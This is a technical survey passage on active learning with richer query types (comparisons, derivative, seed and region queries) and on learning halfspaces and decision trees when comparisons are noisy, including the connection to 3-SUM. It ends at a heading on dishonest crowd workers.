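Membership queries are better suited to instruments than to people. Ben-Eliezer and colleagues point to automated experiments, where the answer comes from a precise measurement. An instrument can measure a mixture of chemicals that nobody has made before.

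Other questions are richer than comparisons but narrower than arbitrary yes/no questions, and each suits a particular class. In the table, the log n bounds are for labelling a pool of n examples, and the log(1/ε) bounds are for a reliable learner that abstains on at most a fraction ε of the data. All the bounds omit constants.

| Query | What the learner asks | Class | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
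| Membership | What is the label of this made-up point? | Halfspaces in d dimensions | d log² d · log n |
| Generalized comparison | Is α times this score more than β times that one? | Halfspaces in d dimensions | d⁴ log d · log n |
| Derivative | Is the score, or one of its derivatives, positive here? | Polynomials of degree r in one variable | r³ log n |
| Odd-one-out | Which feature is out of range, and is it too high or too low? | Boxes with d features | d log(1/ε) |
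| Same-leaf | Do these two examples reach the same leaf? | Decision trees with s leaves and d features | ds² log(1/ε) |
| Seed | Which example in this subset has this label? | Halfspaces in d dimensions with margin γ | d² log n labels and d log(d/γ) seeds |

### Membership queries for halfspaces

If the answers are reliable, a learner needs few membership queries to learn a halfspace in any dimension, whatever the data look like. *Point Location and Active Learning* (Hopkins, Kane and colleagues, 2020) shows how to label any n points in d dimensions with order d log² d · log n queries, allowing a small probability of failure. Because halfspaces can label n points in about n^d ways, no method based on such queries can use fewer than order d log n. A version that never makes an error needs additional queries, whose number grows only slightly faster than d.

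The method uses made-up points to measure scores. Suppose the boundary passes through the origin and a reference point r has a positive label. For any other point v and any number t, the made-up point v − t·r has the score

f(v − t·r) = f(v) − t·f(r),

so its label shows whether the ratio f(v)/f(r) is greater than t. If the ratio lies between −1 and 1, ten queries determine it to within 0.002. When the learner has done this for d perpendicular directions, it knows the weight vector w approximately, apart from its length, and can estimate every score in the pool. It can then label each point whose estimated score is larger than the possible error.

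This leaves the points very near the boundary. The learner changes the coordinates so that the points spread out in all directions, but many scores may still be small. Hopkins and colleagues prove that there is always some k between 1 and d for which the learner can label about k/d of the points with about k queries, up to logarithmic factors. A round that labels fewer points therefore uses proportionally fewer queries, so labelling a fixed share of the pool takes about d queries in total. Repeating this on the order of log n times labels the whole pool. The best previous method needed on the order of d² log n queries.

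### Generalized comparisons

A generalized comparison lets the learner rescale the scores of two examples from the pool, x and x′, before comparing them. The learner chooses numbers α and β and asks whether αf(x) is greater than βf(x′). Setting β to zero gives a label query, and setting α equal to β gives an ordinary comparison.

This is enough to defeat the three-dimensional counterexample, because the learner knows the coordinates and can divide out the factor M^j that hides the position of the negative point. With four points and M = 20, the rescaled scores are:

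| Score function | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g₀ | 1 | 7 | 17 | 31 |
| g₁ | **−1** | 1 | 7 | 17 |
| g₂ | 1 | **−1** | 1 | 7 |
| g₃ | 7 | 1 | **−1** | 1 |
| g₄ | 17 | 7 | 1 | **−1** |

The scores now fall towards the negative point and rise after it. If the learner asks whether f(x₃) is more than 20 times f(x₂), the answer is yes under g₀, g₁ and g₂ and no under g₃ and g₄. A binary search with such questions finds the only candidate for the negative point, and a label query confirms it. For a million points, this takes about 21 queries instead of a million.

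For other pools, the scale factors come from a theorem by Forster, which *Generalized comparison trees for point-location problems* applies to sets of points in which any d are linearly independent. Under the theorem, some linear change of coordinates, followed by scaling every point to length 1, spreads the points so evenly that their average squared score is 1/d for every boundary through the origin, when w also has length 1.

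At least a fraction 1/(2d) of the points therefore have absolute scores above 1/√(2d). If fewer did, they would add less than 1/(2d) to the average squared score, since no absolute score exceeds 1, and the rest would add at most 1/(2d), so the average would be below 1/d. In three dimensions, at least a sixth of the points have absolute scores above 0.4. These points have a large minimal ratio, so comparing their rescaled scores lets the learner infer labels.

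Each round draws about d² points and, on average, labels a fraction of order 1/d of the remaining points. The expected total number of queries is of order d³ log d · log n, and removing the randomness multiplies this by another factor of d. The result also extends to points in any position.

Because α and β can be any real numbers, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues object that such questions require infinite precision. A person answering them would also need to judge ratios, and "this film is 20 times as good as that one" means something only on a scale with a fixed zero. *Generalized comparison trees* suggests ratings from 1 to 10 as a coarse substitute, since two ratings give a rough ratio, but such a scale could not express the 20-fold steps in the counterexample. Nobody has determined whether a fixed, finite list of question types would be enough, even in three dimensions.

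### Derivative queries

Some scores depend on a single quantity, such as time, but go up and down more than once. A polynomial threshold function labels a number x by the sign of a polynomial p(x). Label queries alone fail even for quadratics, because a parabola can be negative at just one of n points.

A derivative query returns the sign of p, or of one of its derivatives, at a point in the pool. If p describes a patient's condition over time, the sign of the first derivative shows whether the patient is recovering or getting sicker, which a doctor can often tell.

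The first derivative of a quadratic is a straight line, so it changes sign only once. The learner finds this change by binary search. The score only falls on one side of the change and only rises on the other, so one more binary search on each side finds all the labels. Each of the three searches takes at most 22 queries for a million points, so labeling them all takes at most 66.

For a polynomial p of degree r, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues start with the derivative of order r − 1, which is a straight line, and work down to p itself. A derivative can change sign twice between neighbouring points without the learner noticing, so they cut the pool into segments on which all the higher derivatives keep the same signs, and prove that the next derivative down must rise or fall steadily across each segment. There are at most order r² segments at each of r levels, so the total number of queries is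 of order r³ log n. Counting the possible labellings gives a lower bound of order r log n.

The method needs every derivative. If the annotator can report all but one, the worst case still returns to order n queries. With a quadratic, for example, a learner without the first derivative has only labels. People can judge whether something is improving, and perhaps whether the improvement is speeding up, but higher derivatives mostly require sensors.

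If the pool and the roots of the polynomial are both drawn at random from an interval, the learner can use labels alone, without derivatives, and needs order r² log n queries up to a factor of log r. It samples points until it has probably found one between each pair of neighbouring roots, then uses binary searches to find where the labels change.

#### Why derivatives fail in two variables

With two variables, derivative queries don't help even for polynomials of degree two. A slightly simpler version of Ben-Eliezer and colleagues' construction shows why. Place n points on the quarter of the unit circle where both coordinates are positive. For each point i, let ℓ_i be a linear score that is positive only at that point, as on Dasgupta's circle, and define

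h_i(x, y) = ℓ_i(x, y) − c(x² + y² − 1).

The extra term changes no labels, because x² + y² − 1 is zero on the circle. But it adds −2cx and −2cy to the two first derivatives, so if c is large enough, both derivatives are negative at every point, whichever i is the true one. The second derivatives are −2c, −2c and 0 for every candidate.

Replacing ℓ_i by the constant −1 gives another candidate, h₀, with the same derivative signs and no positive points. If h₀ is the true score, derivative queries rule out nothing and each label rules out one alternative, so the learner needs all n labels. In one variable, the derivatives show where the score can change direction. In two variables, the learner needs to know how the score changes along the circle, but a steep change across the circle can determine the derivative signs. Ben-Eliezer and colleagues leave open whether adding comparisons would solve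 the problem.

### Asking for a reason or a grouping

A learner can also ask why an example has its label. *Bounded Memory Active Learning through Enriched Queries* studies this for boxes, the rules that accept an example if every feature lies within its own range. When an example is outside the box, an odd-one-out query returns one out-of-range feature and whether it is too high or too low. For instance, a diner who sends back a dish might explain that the meat was overcooked.

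If the answer is that a dish's meat was cooked too long, the learner can also rule out every dish whose meat was cooked at least as long. For each feature, the learner needs to store at most four examples: the accepted ones with the lowest and highest values, the highest value that was too low, and the lowest that was too high. With 20 features, it stores at most 80 examples, however many it is given.

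The general name for this property is lossless sample compression. A class has a lossless compression of size k if every set of examples has a subset of at most k examples whose query answers imply every label implied by the answers about the whole set. The learner keeps such a subset and reads examples until it finds 6k new ones whose labels do not follow from the answers it has. It then asks every question about the old and new examples together and compresses them to k again. Order log(1/ε) rounds are enough. For boxes, k is of order d and the learner needs order d log(1/ε) queries, whereas no finite number of labels alone is enough for a reliable learner.

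Decision trees, which classify an example by asking a series of questions about single features, also have small compressions if the learner may ask whether two examples reach the same leaf. Each leaf is a box, so if several examples share a leaf, everything in the smallest box around them does too. With d features, the learner keeps only the examples with the lowest and highest value of each feature, which is at most 2d per leaf. For a tree with ten leaves and 20 features, that is at most 400 examples. The number of queries is of order ds² log(1/ε) for s leaves, and the learner doesn't need to know s in advance.

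These questions are easier to answer than a request to classify a blurred image, but they depend more on the assumed form of the rule. For example, a diner who dislikes a dish because two flavours clash cannot name any one ingredient that is out of range. Two people might also like the same films but sort them into different genres, so the annotator's groups need not match the leaves of any small tree.

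### Asking for an example

In a seed query, the learner names a subset of the pool and a label, and receives any example in the subset with that label, or "none" if there isn't one. On Dasgupta's circle, one seed query finds the lone positive point. The lower bound from the inference dimension doesn't apply to seed queries, because one answer can depend on the whole pool.

With seed queries alone, a learner can use the Halving method. It labels each point by majority vote among all the labellings that fit the answers so far, then asks for a negative example among the points labelled positive and a positive example among those labelled negative. If neither exists, the majority vote is correct. Otherwise, the answer eliminates at least half of the remaining labellings. This takes at most about 80 seed queries for a million points in the plane, and order d log n for n points in d dimensions.

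Taking the vote is the hard part. Except in special cases, nobody knows how to do it in polynomial time when d is large. Bressan, Lattanzi and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning of Classifiers with Label and Seed Queries*, avoid the vote by combining the two kinds of query. They assume that the gap between the classes is more than γ times the diameter of each class, measured in a way that may differ between classes. Their algorithm has two phases:

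1. The learner labels random examples until it has about d² with the same label. It draws the smallest ellipsoid around them, sets aside all the pool points inside it, and repeats for about log n rounds. The ellipsoids show how far each class extends in each direction, which lets the learner rescale the data.
2. The learner proposes a boundary and uses seed queries to ask for a point on the wrong side. Each counterexample eliminates a fixed share of the possible boundaries.

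In total, the learner uses order d² log n labels and d log(d/γ) seeds. For a million points in ten dimensions with γ = 0.01, this is about 2,000 labels and 100 seeds before constants. With labels alone, the lower bound is of order (1 + 1/γ)^((d−1)/2), or about a billion, so the learner may have to query the whole pool. Bressan and colleagues also prove that for small γ any method needs at least order d log(1/γ) queries, counting both kinds.

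They consider a seed query more work than a label, but the number of queries doesn't reflect how much more. Finding a photograph of a car in a large subset is easy if it contains many, but an annotator must check the whole subset to answer "none" correctly. If all the points on the circle are negative, one seed query reveals this, but the annotator may have to look at a million examples to answer it.

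Kontonis and colleagues address part of this problem with region queries, which ask whether a region contains an example with a given label. They define the allowed regions independently of the data, so a question can describe a region simply instead of listing examples. For half-planes, two crossing lines can divide the pool into four parts of about equal size. The true boundary passes through at most three of them, so at least one part has points of only one label. Asking whether each part contains a positive example and whether it contains a negative one takes at most eight queries and labels about a quarter of the pool. Repeating this process labels a million points with fewer than 400 queries. The method still requires someone who can answer for a whole region without examining every example in it.

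### Keeping to labels

Black and colleagues instead keep the plain label query and restrict the boundary to D known directions, which requires on the order of D + log n labels. The D term is unavoidable because the circle can contain D points, each with its own direction in which a boundary cuts off only that point. The log n term comes from finding a threshold, which the learner must do even when it knows the direction.

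Their algorithm uses only the order of the points along each direction, so it works for any D rankings of the pool, as long as at least one puts all the negative examples before the positive ones. The rankings could come from 50 spreadsheet columns or 50 reviewers, and the learner doesn't need to know which ranking separates the examples this way.

The number of directions grows quickly when the rule combines features. With 20 features, each with a weight of −1, 0 or 1, there are 800 possible directions if at most two weights are nonzero, and 9,920 if at most three are. The method is practical for very simple rules, but it soon needs more labels than a moderate pool contains.

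For decision trees, richer queries can become worthwhile at depth two. A tree of depth one thresholds a single feature, so labels are enough. With depth two, the learner may have to query every label. For example, on the points (j, −j), the rule "the first feature is at least i and the second is at least −i" accepts only the point with j = i. With same-leaf queries, the learner can use binary search to find the last point that shares a leaf with the leftmost one, and the next point is the accepted one. This takes about 20 queries for a million points, as long as the annotator can say which rejected examples belong together.

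### From halfspaces to 3-SUM

Learning halfspaces is equivalent to an older problem in computational geometry called point location. A set of hyperplanes divides space into cells, and the task is to find the cell that contains an unknown point. The label of an example x is the sign of w·x, which stays the same if we swap w and x, so we can treat the hidden vector w as the unknown point and each example as a hyperplane. Finding all the labels then means finding the cell that contains w.

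This lets results about comparisons answer questions about arithmetic. The 3-SUM problem asks whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero. Its translation is as follows:

- The hidden vector w is the list of numbers (a₁, …, aₙ).
- The pool has one example for each set of three numbers, with a 1 in those three positions and a 0 everywhere else.
- The score w·x is the sum of the three numbers. A label query returns whether the sum is positive, negative or zero, and a comparison returns which of two sums is larger.

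For the numbers −5, −3, 1, 4 and 10, the pool has ten examples. The example (1, 0, 1, 1, 0) has a score of −5 + 1 + 4 = 0, so the answer is yes.

Comparisons help because the sums overlap. If two triples differ only in that one contains a₃ and the other a₄, comparing their sums shows which of the two numbers is larger. With 1,000 numbers, there are about 166 million triples, and that one answer settles 497,503 comparisons between triples, one for each choice of the other two numbers.

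Kane and colleagues use the inference dimension to turn this into a bound. Every example has small whole-number coordinates that add up to 3, so the inference dimension is at most of order n. Each round takes order n log n queries with Fredman's sorting method. The pool has about n³/6 examples, so order log n rounds are enough, for a total of order n log² n queries. For k-SUM, which concerns sums of k numbers, the bound is of order kn log² n.

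The result is a linear decision tree, in which each question about the input depends on the earlier answers and only the number of questions counts. Earlier trees appear in *Solving k-SUM using few linear queries* (Cardinal, Iacono and Ooms, 2015) and *The Decision Tree Complexity for k-SUM is at most Nearly Quadratic* (Ezra and Sharir, 2018). Their questions could be about any weighted sum of the inputs, so those questions are membership queries. The table omits constants and factors that depend only on k.

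| Questions allowed | 3-SUM | 10-SUM |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of sums of k numbers only | n² | n⁵ |
| Any weighted sum (Cardinal and colleagues) | n³ log³ n | n³ log³ n |
| Any weighted sum (Ezra and Sharir) | n² log² n | n² log² n |
| Signs and comparisons (Kane and colleagues) | n log² n | n log² n |

Erickson proved a lower bound that matches the upper bound in the top row, so a tree limited to labels cannot do better. Comparisons reduce 10-SUM from n⁵ to almost n, and each query involves at most 2k numbers, which the tree only adds and subtracts. The general membership algorithm of Hopkins and colleagues, which can make up any point to query, would give n log³ n for 3-SUM. On this pool, simple queries that suit the structure of the examples therefore have a slightly better bound.

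Richer queries also help with sorting. Suppose we have two lists of n numbers and want to sort all n² sums of one number from each. Fredman showed that this takes order n² comparisons between sums. Kane and colleagues showed that order n log² n queries are enough if we may also compare the differences between sums.

These figures exclude the time needed to choose the queries and work out what the answers imply. Cardinal and colleagues, who count queries and running time separately, give an algorithm for 3-SUM that uses about n³ queries but takes about n¹⁰ steps, up to logarithmic factors. Simple methods solve the problem in about n² steps. Kane and colleagues' tree uses far fewer queries, but they leave open whether it leads to a fast algorithm. Earlier decision trees had led to algorithms that cut only logarithmic factors from the quadratic running time. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (October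 2026), in "Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...", lowered the exponent of the running time from 2 to 1.9992. By 2017, the exponent for the number of queries had already fallen to 1, apart from logarithmic factors.

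## Learning when comparisons are noisy

The linear program used for inference treats every answer as certain, so a wrong answer rules out the true score function and can cause any number of wrong labels. Let the true score be 3 − y, where y is the second coordinate. The points q = (0, 1) and p = (−2, 2) are both positive, with scores of 2 and 1. If the annotator wrongly answers that p scores higher, the learner concludes that the score never falls in the direction from q to p, and labels every point on the ray from q through p positive. The score actually drops by 1 with each step the length of the one from q to p, so the learner mislabels every point on the ray more than two steps from q, while treating those labels as proved.

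Some errors make the answers contradictory, as when an annotator puts A above B, B above C and C above A. No score function fits such answers, so the learner can tell that at least one is wrong but not which. If the answers contain errors but still fit some incorrect score function, the learner cannot detect the errors.

There are two ways to handle noisy comparisons. In *Noise-Tolerant Interactive Learning Using Pairwise Comparisons*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017) give up inference and use comparisons only to sort the examples. Hopkins and colleagues keep inference but restrict it to answers they can check against many others.

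### Errors that asking again cannot remove

If an annotator had an independent 10% chance of error on each answer, the learner could ask every question 15 times and take the majority answer, which would be wrong about once in 30,000 questions. Persistent errors are harder to handle because repeating a question always gets the same answer.

In *An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults*, Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues (2025) review how comparison errors affect sorting. If errors are fresh each time a comparison is repeated, order n log n comparisons are enough to sort n items perfectly with high probability. If errors are persistent, so that repeating a comparison always gives the same answer, no method can do this. The reason is that when two items are neighbours in the true order, every other item is above both or below both. Only the direct comparison shows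 which of the two is higher, so no other comparison can correct it if it is wrong. A list of 1,000 items contains 500 separate pairs of neighbours, and at a 10% error rate the chance that all 500 answers are right is about one in 10²³.

The same problem affects labels. If one example makes up half the data and its label is persistently wrong, the learner may be unable to detect the error. Hopkins and colleagues therefore assume that the data come from a continuous distribution, in which no single point has positive probability and a majority vote among neighbouring examples can correct a wrong label.

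How much a learner can recover depends on the pattern of the errors. The results below use three models:

- **Adversarial noise** allows any pattern of errors but limits the share of wrong answers.
- **Massart noise** makes every answer correct with probability at least 1/2 + λ. The number λ is the annotator's advantage over a coin flip, so λ = 0.4 means that each answer is right at least 90% of the time.
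- **Tsybakov noise** lets the advantage shrink to zero near the boundary. In the version that Hopkins and colleagues use, a label at distance t from the boundary is right with probability of about 1/2 + c·t^(κ−1), where c is a constant. At κ = 1 the advantage is constant, as under Massart noise. A larger κ means a wider zone of near-random answers.

The third model has a version for comparisons, in which t is the difference between the two scores. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (2024) uses such a model, adding a random number to the score difference before taking its sign. If that number has a standard normal distribution, the annotator orders two examples correctly 98% of the time when their scores differ by 2, but only 54% when they differ by 0.1.

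### Sort first, then search

Xu and colleagues call their routine Active Data Generation with Adversarial Comparisons, or ADGAC. It takes a set of unlabelled examples and labels nearly all of them correctly:

1. Sort the examples with quicksort, using the noisy comparisons. An annotator's answer may depend on which example comes first in the question, so the learner picks that order at random.
2. Cut the sorted list into groups, each containing a share ε/2 of the examples.
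3. Run a binary search over the groups. At each step, query the labels of a few random members of the middle group and take the majority. If it is positive, continue in the lower half of the list, and otherwise in the upper half.
4. Label every group above the final one positive and every group below it negative. Give the final group its own majority label.

Suppose there are 10,000 examples, the target error is 1%, and labels are wrong 20% of the time. The list has 200 groups of 50, so the search takes eight steps. With 15 labels per step, a majority vote in a group whose examples all have the same true label is wrong about 0.4% of the time, so all eight votes are right about 97% of the time. The learner uses 120 labels, and it would need no more for a list ten times as long.

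Quicksort makes about 156,000 comparisons to sort 10,000 examples, so the routine on its own saves labels but not total queries. Xu and colleagues therefore use it inside existing active learners. In each round, such a learner draws new examples, discards those on which all its remaining candidate classifiers agree, and normally queries the labels of the rest. ADGAC replaces that last step, so the learner sorts only the examples on which the candidates disagree.

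For homogeneous halfspaces and log-concave data, the examples in dispute lie in a narrow band around the current guess, as in the method of Balcan and Long. The learner then needs on the order of log(1/ε) · log(1/δ) labels, as it would for a threshold on a line, regardless of the dimension d. It also needs on the order of d log(1/ε) comparisons, up to logarithmic factors in d and 1/δ, so moving from 10 features to 1,000 multiplies the comparisons by at least 100 and leaves the number of labels unchanged.

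Combining comparisons with labels also helps when the labels have Tsybakov noise. Learning from labels alone takes at least order d · (1/ε)^(2κ−2) queries, while learning from both takes order d + (1/ε)^(2κ−2). At d = 100, κ = 1.5 and ε = 1%, that is 10,000 queries against 200, ignoring constants and logarithms. The learner uses comparisons to find the direction, which takes a number of queries that depends on d, and uses the noisy labels only to find the threshold. This assumes that the comparisons are almost free of error.

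### How many pairs may be in the wrong order

Xu and colleagues define the comparison error ν′ as the probability that two randomly drawn examples have different true labels and the annotator ranks the negative one higher. This definition is unusually lenient because it ignores mistakes in ordering examples with the same label. A cut that separates positives from negatives doesn't depend on the order within either side.

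The tolerance is nevertheless small. If the learner uses labels only to choose a cut in the sorted list, Xu and colleagues prove that the best classification error it can guarantee is

√ν′.

Achieving a classification error of ε requires a comparison error of at most ε². For a 1% classification error, the annotator can misorder at most about 0.01% of pairs.

In the worst case, an annotator comparing 10,000 examples cannot tell the 100 lowest-scoring positives from the 100 highest-scoring negatives, so the sorted list interleaves them evenly. These 200 examples form 100 × 100 = 10,000 mixed pairs, and half of them, 5,000, are in the wrong order. The whole list has about 50 million pairs, so the comparison error is 0.01%. A cut at the bottom of the interleaved stretch mislabels the 100 negatives, a cut at the top mislabels the 100 positives, and a cut in the middle mislabels 50 of each. Every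 cut mislabels at least 100 examples, or 1%. The tolerance is the square of the target because a confusion that affects a share ε of the examples on each side involves only a share ε² of the pairs.

This is stricter when the classes are more balanced. If half the examples are positive, half of all pairs have different labels, and the annotator can misorder at most one in 5,000 of those pairs. If only 1% of the examples are negative, under 2% of pairs have different labels, and the annotator can misorder about one in 200 of them.

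The guarantee for ADGAC is stricter, because it must also hold on unlucky runs. On average, quicksort misorders no more pairs than the annotator does, but a bad run can misorder many more. Allowing for such runs adds a factor of δ, so the requirement becomes ν′ ≤ Cε²δ for a small constant C. For ε = 1% and δ = 5%, the constants in the proof permit about two misordered pairs per billion. Xu and colleagues were not trying to optimise these constants, and the worst case above suggests that the routine tolerates far more errors, but the theorem does not cover an annotator with an ordinary error rate.

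Ordinary random errors exceed even the ε² limit. An annotator who gets each comparison wrong 10% of the time has a comparison error of 5% on balanced classes, which is 500 times the limit for a 1% target. Xu and colleagues suggest learning the comparison function first. The learner treats each pair as an example and the annotator's answer as its noisy label, and fits a rule that predicts the correct answer for any pair. It then sorts with the rule instead of the annotator. Persistent errors do no harm here, because the learner asks about many different pairs. With Massart noise, the number of comparisons this step needs grows only like log(1/ν′). With Tsybakov noise and κ = 2, it grows like 1/ν′², which is 100 million at ν′ = 0.01%.

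### Comparisons cannot find the threshold

However accurate the comparisons are, the learner still needs some labels, because adding a constant to f changes no comparison. Xu and colleagues turn this into a lower bound. They place a share 24ε of the data at one point and the rest at another, and consider two thresholds that disagree only about the smaller group. The learner has to settle the matter with labels. If each label is right with probability 1/2 + γ, this takes on the order of

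(1/γ²) · log(1/δ)

labels. Under Massart noise, γ is a constant and the cost is small. Under Tsybakov noise, γ can be as small as ε^(κ−1), which gives the (1/ε)^(2κ−2) labels in the upper bound. ADGAC therefore uses close to the minimum number of labels.

The forgiving definition of comparison error ignores pairs with equal labels, so an annotator may answer those pairs arbitrarily. Such an annotator could answer every comparison by looking up the two labels, and two label queries would then reveal as much as any comparison. A learner working with this annotator needs at least half as many queries in total as it would with labels alone, which on Dasgupta's circle is still on the order of 1/ε. The logarithmic totals for the circle came from comparing points on the same side of the boundary, and this definition doesn't require those answers to be correct.

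In *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd*, Zeng and Shen (2021) describe the benefit of comparison-based learning as replacing labels with comparisons, without reducing the total number of queries. This is true for halfspaces in general, but not for classes with a finite inference dimension or for the well-behaved distributions of Hopkins, Kane and Lovett. To keep the smaller total in those cases, the learner also needs correct comparisons between points on the same side of the decision boundary.

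### Inference from well-separated points

Hopkins and colleagues obtain such comparisons by sorting. They start from an algorithm by Braverman and Mossel that searches for the order contradicting the fewest of the annotator's answers. Under Massart noise with independent errors, with high probability every item in this order is within order log n places of its true position, where the constant depends on λ. Two items that are far apart in the list are therefore almost certainly in the right order, though neighbours may not be. Geissmann and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee a smaller displacement than order log n, so some gap between the items is unavoidable.

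The learner uses this to build a small set of trustworthy answers. For a class with inference dimension k, each round works as follows:

1. Draw a set of helper points from the part of the data whose labels are still unknown. Add an imaginary point with a score of zero, so that a label query becomes a comparison with this point, and sort them all.
2. Draw 32k + 16 new points and slot each one into the sorted list by binary search. At every step, compare the new point with a whole block of helpers and follow the majority.
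3. Select 4k of the new points that are several blocks apart from each other and from the zero point. With high probability, their positions in the list give all their labels and comparisons correctly.
4. Give only these answers to the linear program, label everything they imply, and start again with the remaining points.

For half-planes, k = 5, so each round slots in 176 new points and keeps 20.

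The helpers and the new points have to be separate because the coverage argument treats one extra point as interchangeable with the points in the sample, and adding a point to the helpers could change the whole best order. The new points do not affect each other's positions, so the argument still applies to them. The guarantee is weaker than in the noiseless case, where a sample of 4k points is enough to infer more than three quarters of the remaining data on average. Here the proof guarantees only about one sixtieth per round, partly because the learner discards most of the points it has inserted into the order.

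Hopkins and colleagues call the resulting learner almost reliable. For a chosen small probability δ_r, it gives no point a wrong label with probability at least 1 − δ_r. Like a reliable learner, it may abstain, but with probability at least 1 − δ_u it does so on at most a share ε of the data. An ordinary guarantee of 99% accuracy allows one wrong label in every hundred, whereas setting δ_r to 1% means that at least 99 runs in 100 contain no wrong labels, though the remaining runs may contain many.

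Whether the errors are independent matters as much as how many there are. If an annotator systematically underrates one kind of example, every helper in a block produces the same mistake, so the majority vote is wrong too.

### The price in λ

For a class with inference dimension k, the number of queries is of order

k · λ^(−10) · log(1/ε) · log²(1/δ_r) · log(1/δ_u),

up to smaller logarithmic factors. The dependence on ε is still logarithmic. Greater reliability is cheap too, since lowering δ_r from 5% to 0.1% multiplies the bound by about five. The annotator's accuracy is what dominates it.

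| Each answer is right at least | λ | Factor λ^(−10) in the queries | λ^(−5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 0.4 | 9,537 | 98 |
| 75% of the time | 0.25 | 1,048,576 | 1,024 |
| 60% of the time | 0.1 | 10,000,000,000 | 100,000 |

The tenth power is the product of two fifth powers. The learner needs on the order of k/λ⁵ helper points to make the blocks long enough, and sorting them takes on the order of 1/λ⁵ comparisons per point. Hopkins and colleagues prove no matching lower bound, so a better analysis may reduce the power. The number of repetitions needed to remove fresh errors grows only like 1/λ², which is about 6 at λ = 0.4 and 100 at λ = 0.1.

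Taken at face value, the formula gives about six million queries for half-planes with ε = 1%, δ_r = δ_u = 5% and answers that are 90% accurate. A passive learner needs only on the order of 1/ε labels for an ordinary error guarantee, so the theorem guarantees fewer queries only once ε falls to around one in ten million. At realistic error rates, the theorem is useful because it guarantees reliability, which no finite number of labels can provide on the circle.

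Running time is also an obstacle, because it is a polynomial whose exponent grows like λ^(−5) (last column of the table). The large exponent comes from Braverman and Mossel's sorting algorithm. Geissmann and colleagues derive a running time of n^(3+f(p)) for that algorithm, where p is the error rate and f(p) is roughly 110,525/(1 − 2p)⁴. At p = 10%, the exponent is about 270,000.

A later algorithm by Geissmann and colleagues, RiffleSort, sorts n items in order n log n time and still leaves every item within order log n places of its true position. It starts with a few items and repeatedly inserts a batch as large as the current list, repairing the order after each batch. If every comparison has the same error rate, it works for any rate below 1/4. If the learner knows only an upper limit on the error rates, as under Massart noise, that limit must be below 1/11, which rules out an annotator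 with error rates of up to 10%. It is not known whether an equally fast method exists for every error rate below one half. Hopkins and colleagues point out that a faster sorting method would speed up their learner, so RiffleSort should make the learner practical to run when answers are at least 91% accurate, although the large query bound would remain.

#### What labels alone can do

Combining the method with average inference dimension extends it to halfspaces in any dimension, on the same distributions as in the noise-free case, using on the order of d · λ^(−10) · log³(1/ε) queries. Hopkins and colleagues presented this as the first efficient method for halfspaces with an offset under Massart noise on these distributions.

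Comparisons have kept this advantage. *Improved Algorithms for Efficient Active Learning Halfspaces with Massart and Tsybakov Noise* (Zhang and Li, 2021) gives an efficient active learner that uses labels alone, but only for homogeneous halfspaces. When the boundary has an offset and the data are not Gaussian, Mazumdar, Mukherjee and Vardhan (2026), in *Rare-Tail Statistics For Learning Biased Gaussian Halfspaces with Label Noise*, know of no efficient learner that approaches the best possible error under Massart noise without comparisons. For arbitrary data distributions, efficient label-based methods guarantee only an error close to the maximum noise rate. For example, if a few examples have labels that are wrong 20% of the time and the rest are clean, the best halfspace might disagree with 1% of the labels, but these methods guarantee only about 20% error.

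The two-step learner for log-concave data could lead to a more efficient method when reliability isn't needed. This learner uses comparisons to label the differences between examples. If the comparisons have Massart noise, these labels do too, and Zhang and Li's method should be able to find the direction from them. A binary search with majority votes would then find the offset. Xu and colleagues considered labelling differences this way but rejected it for their setting because their definition of comparison error allows any answer on pairs with the same label.

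### When answers approach coin flips

The Massart noise model assumes that annotators are better than chance by a fixed amount on every question, even about examples on the boundary. Mazumdar and colleagues, however, cite evidence that crowd workers tend to agree on typical examples but give nearly random labels to ambiguous ones.

Under this kind of noise, the number of queries also grows as a power of 1/ε. Hopkins and colleagues show this with data spread evenly over a square and two parallel boundaries a distance 2ε apart. As before, only labels can distinguish the boundaries. Suppose a label at distance t from the boundary is right with probability 1/2 + t, which corresponds to κ = 2, and let ε = 1%. Halfway between the two boundaries, a label is positive 51% of the time under one and 49% under the other. Distinguishing them with 95% confidence takes about 6,800 labels. Examples farther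 from the boundaries help little more, because moving the boundary by 0.02 changes the accuracy of their labels by only two percentage points. For ε = 0.1%, it takes almost 700,000 labels.

This matches Xu and colleagues' lower bound of (1/ε)^(2κ−2) labels, which is 1/ε² at κ = 2. Hopkins and colleagues prove a weaker bound for the square, of order 1/ε for κ ≥ 2 and 1/ε^(κ−1) for smaller κ, but it still rules out a logarithmic total. They conclude that the main advantage of comparisons in this setting is reliability.

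How much this matters depends on what counts as an error. The bounds above concern the share of examples that the learner puts on the wrong side of the true boundary. Someone who only wants to predict the annotator's labels loses little accuracy by misplacing the boundary among examples that the annotator labels at random. With κ = 2, misclassifying a strip that holds 10% of the data lowers the agreement with the annotator by about one percentage point. To stay within one percentage point of the best possible agreement, the learner can therefore use ε = 0.1 instead of 0.01, which reduces the factor 1/ε² from 10,000 to 100.

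#### Learning from near ties

Comparisons between examples with nearly equal scores are also close to random, so the noisy sorting method fails on them. Hopkins and colleagues use this randomness to identify such examples, by looking for a group in which every example beats about half of the others. With high probability, a large group of this kind consists mostly of examples with nearly equal scores.

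Knowing that scores are nearly equal allows inferences of its own. Suppose no example scores between −γ and γ, and the scores in a group differ by at most γ/d. The whole group then has one label, which the learner finds by majority vote. The label also extends some way outside the group. If

x = a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ,

where the weights add up to 1 and their absolute values add up to at most d + 1, then the score of x can differ from the group's typical score by at most about γ, which is too little to change its sign. Any group of at least 24d log(d + 1) examples contains one whose label follows from the others in this way. In ten dimensions, that is about 575 examples. If no such group exists, most comparisons are reliable enough for the sorting method.

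With a gap of γ around the boundary and a finite inference dimension, the total number of queries is again logarithmic in 1/ε, even though the answers to many comparisons are still nearly random. Learning from labels alone can take far more queries, even with a gap. For example, when the data lie in small balls around the corners of a 20-dimensional hypercube, an almost reliable learner without comparisons needs at least 2¹⁹ (524,288) labels.

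This method shows that reliable learning is possible under such noise, but its bounds are very large. Without a gap, the query bound contains the factor (1/ε)^(14(κ−1)) and improves on the known bounds for labels alone only if κ is between 1 and 15/14, which is very close to Massart noise. The algorithm also checks every subset of a certain size for near ties, so its running time is exponential and it is too slow to run on a large sample.

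### Crowds with dishonest workers

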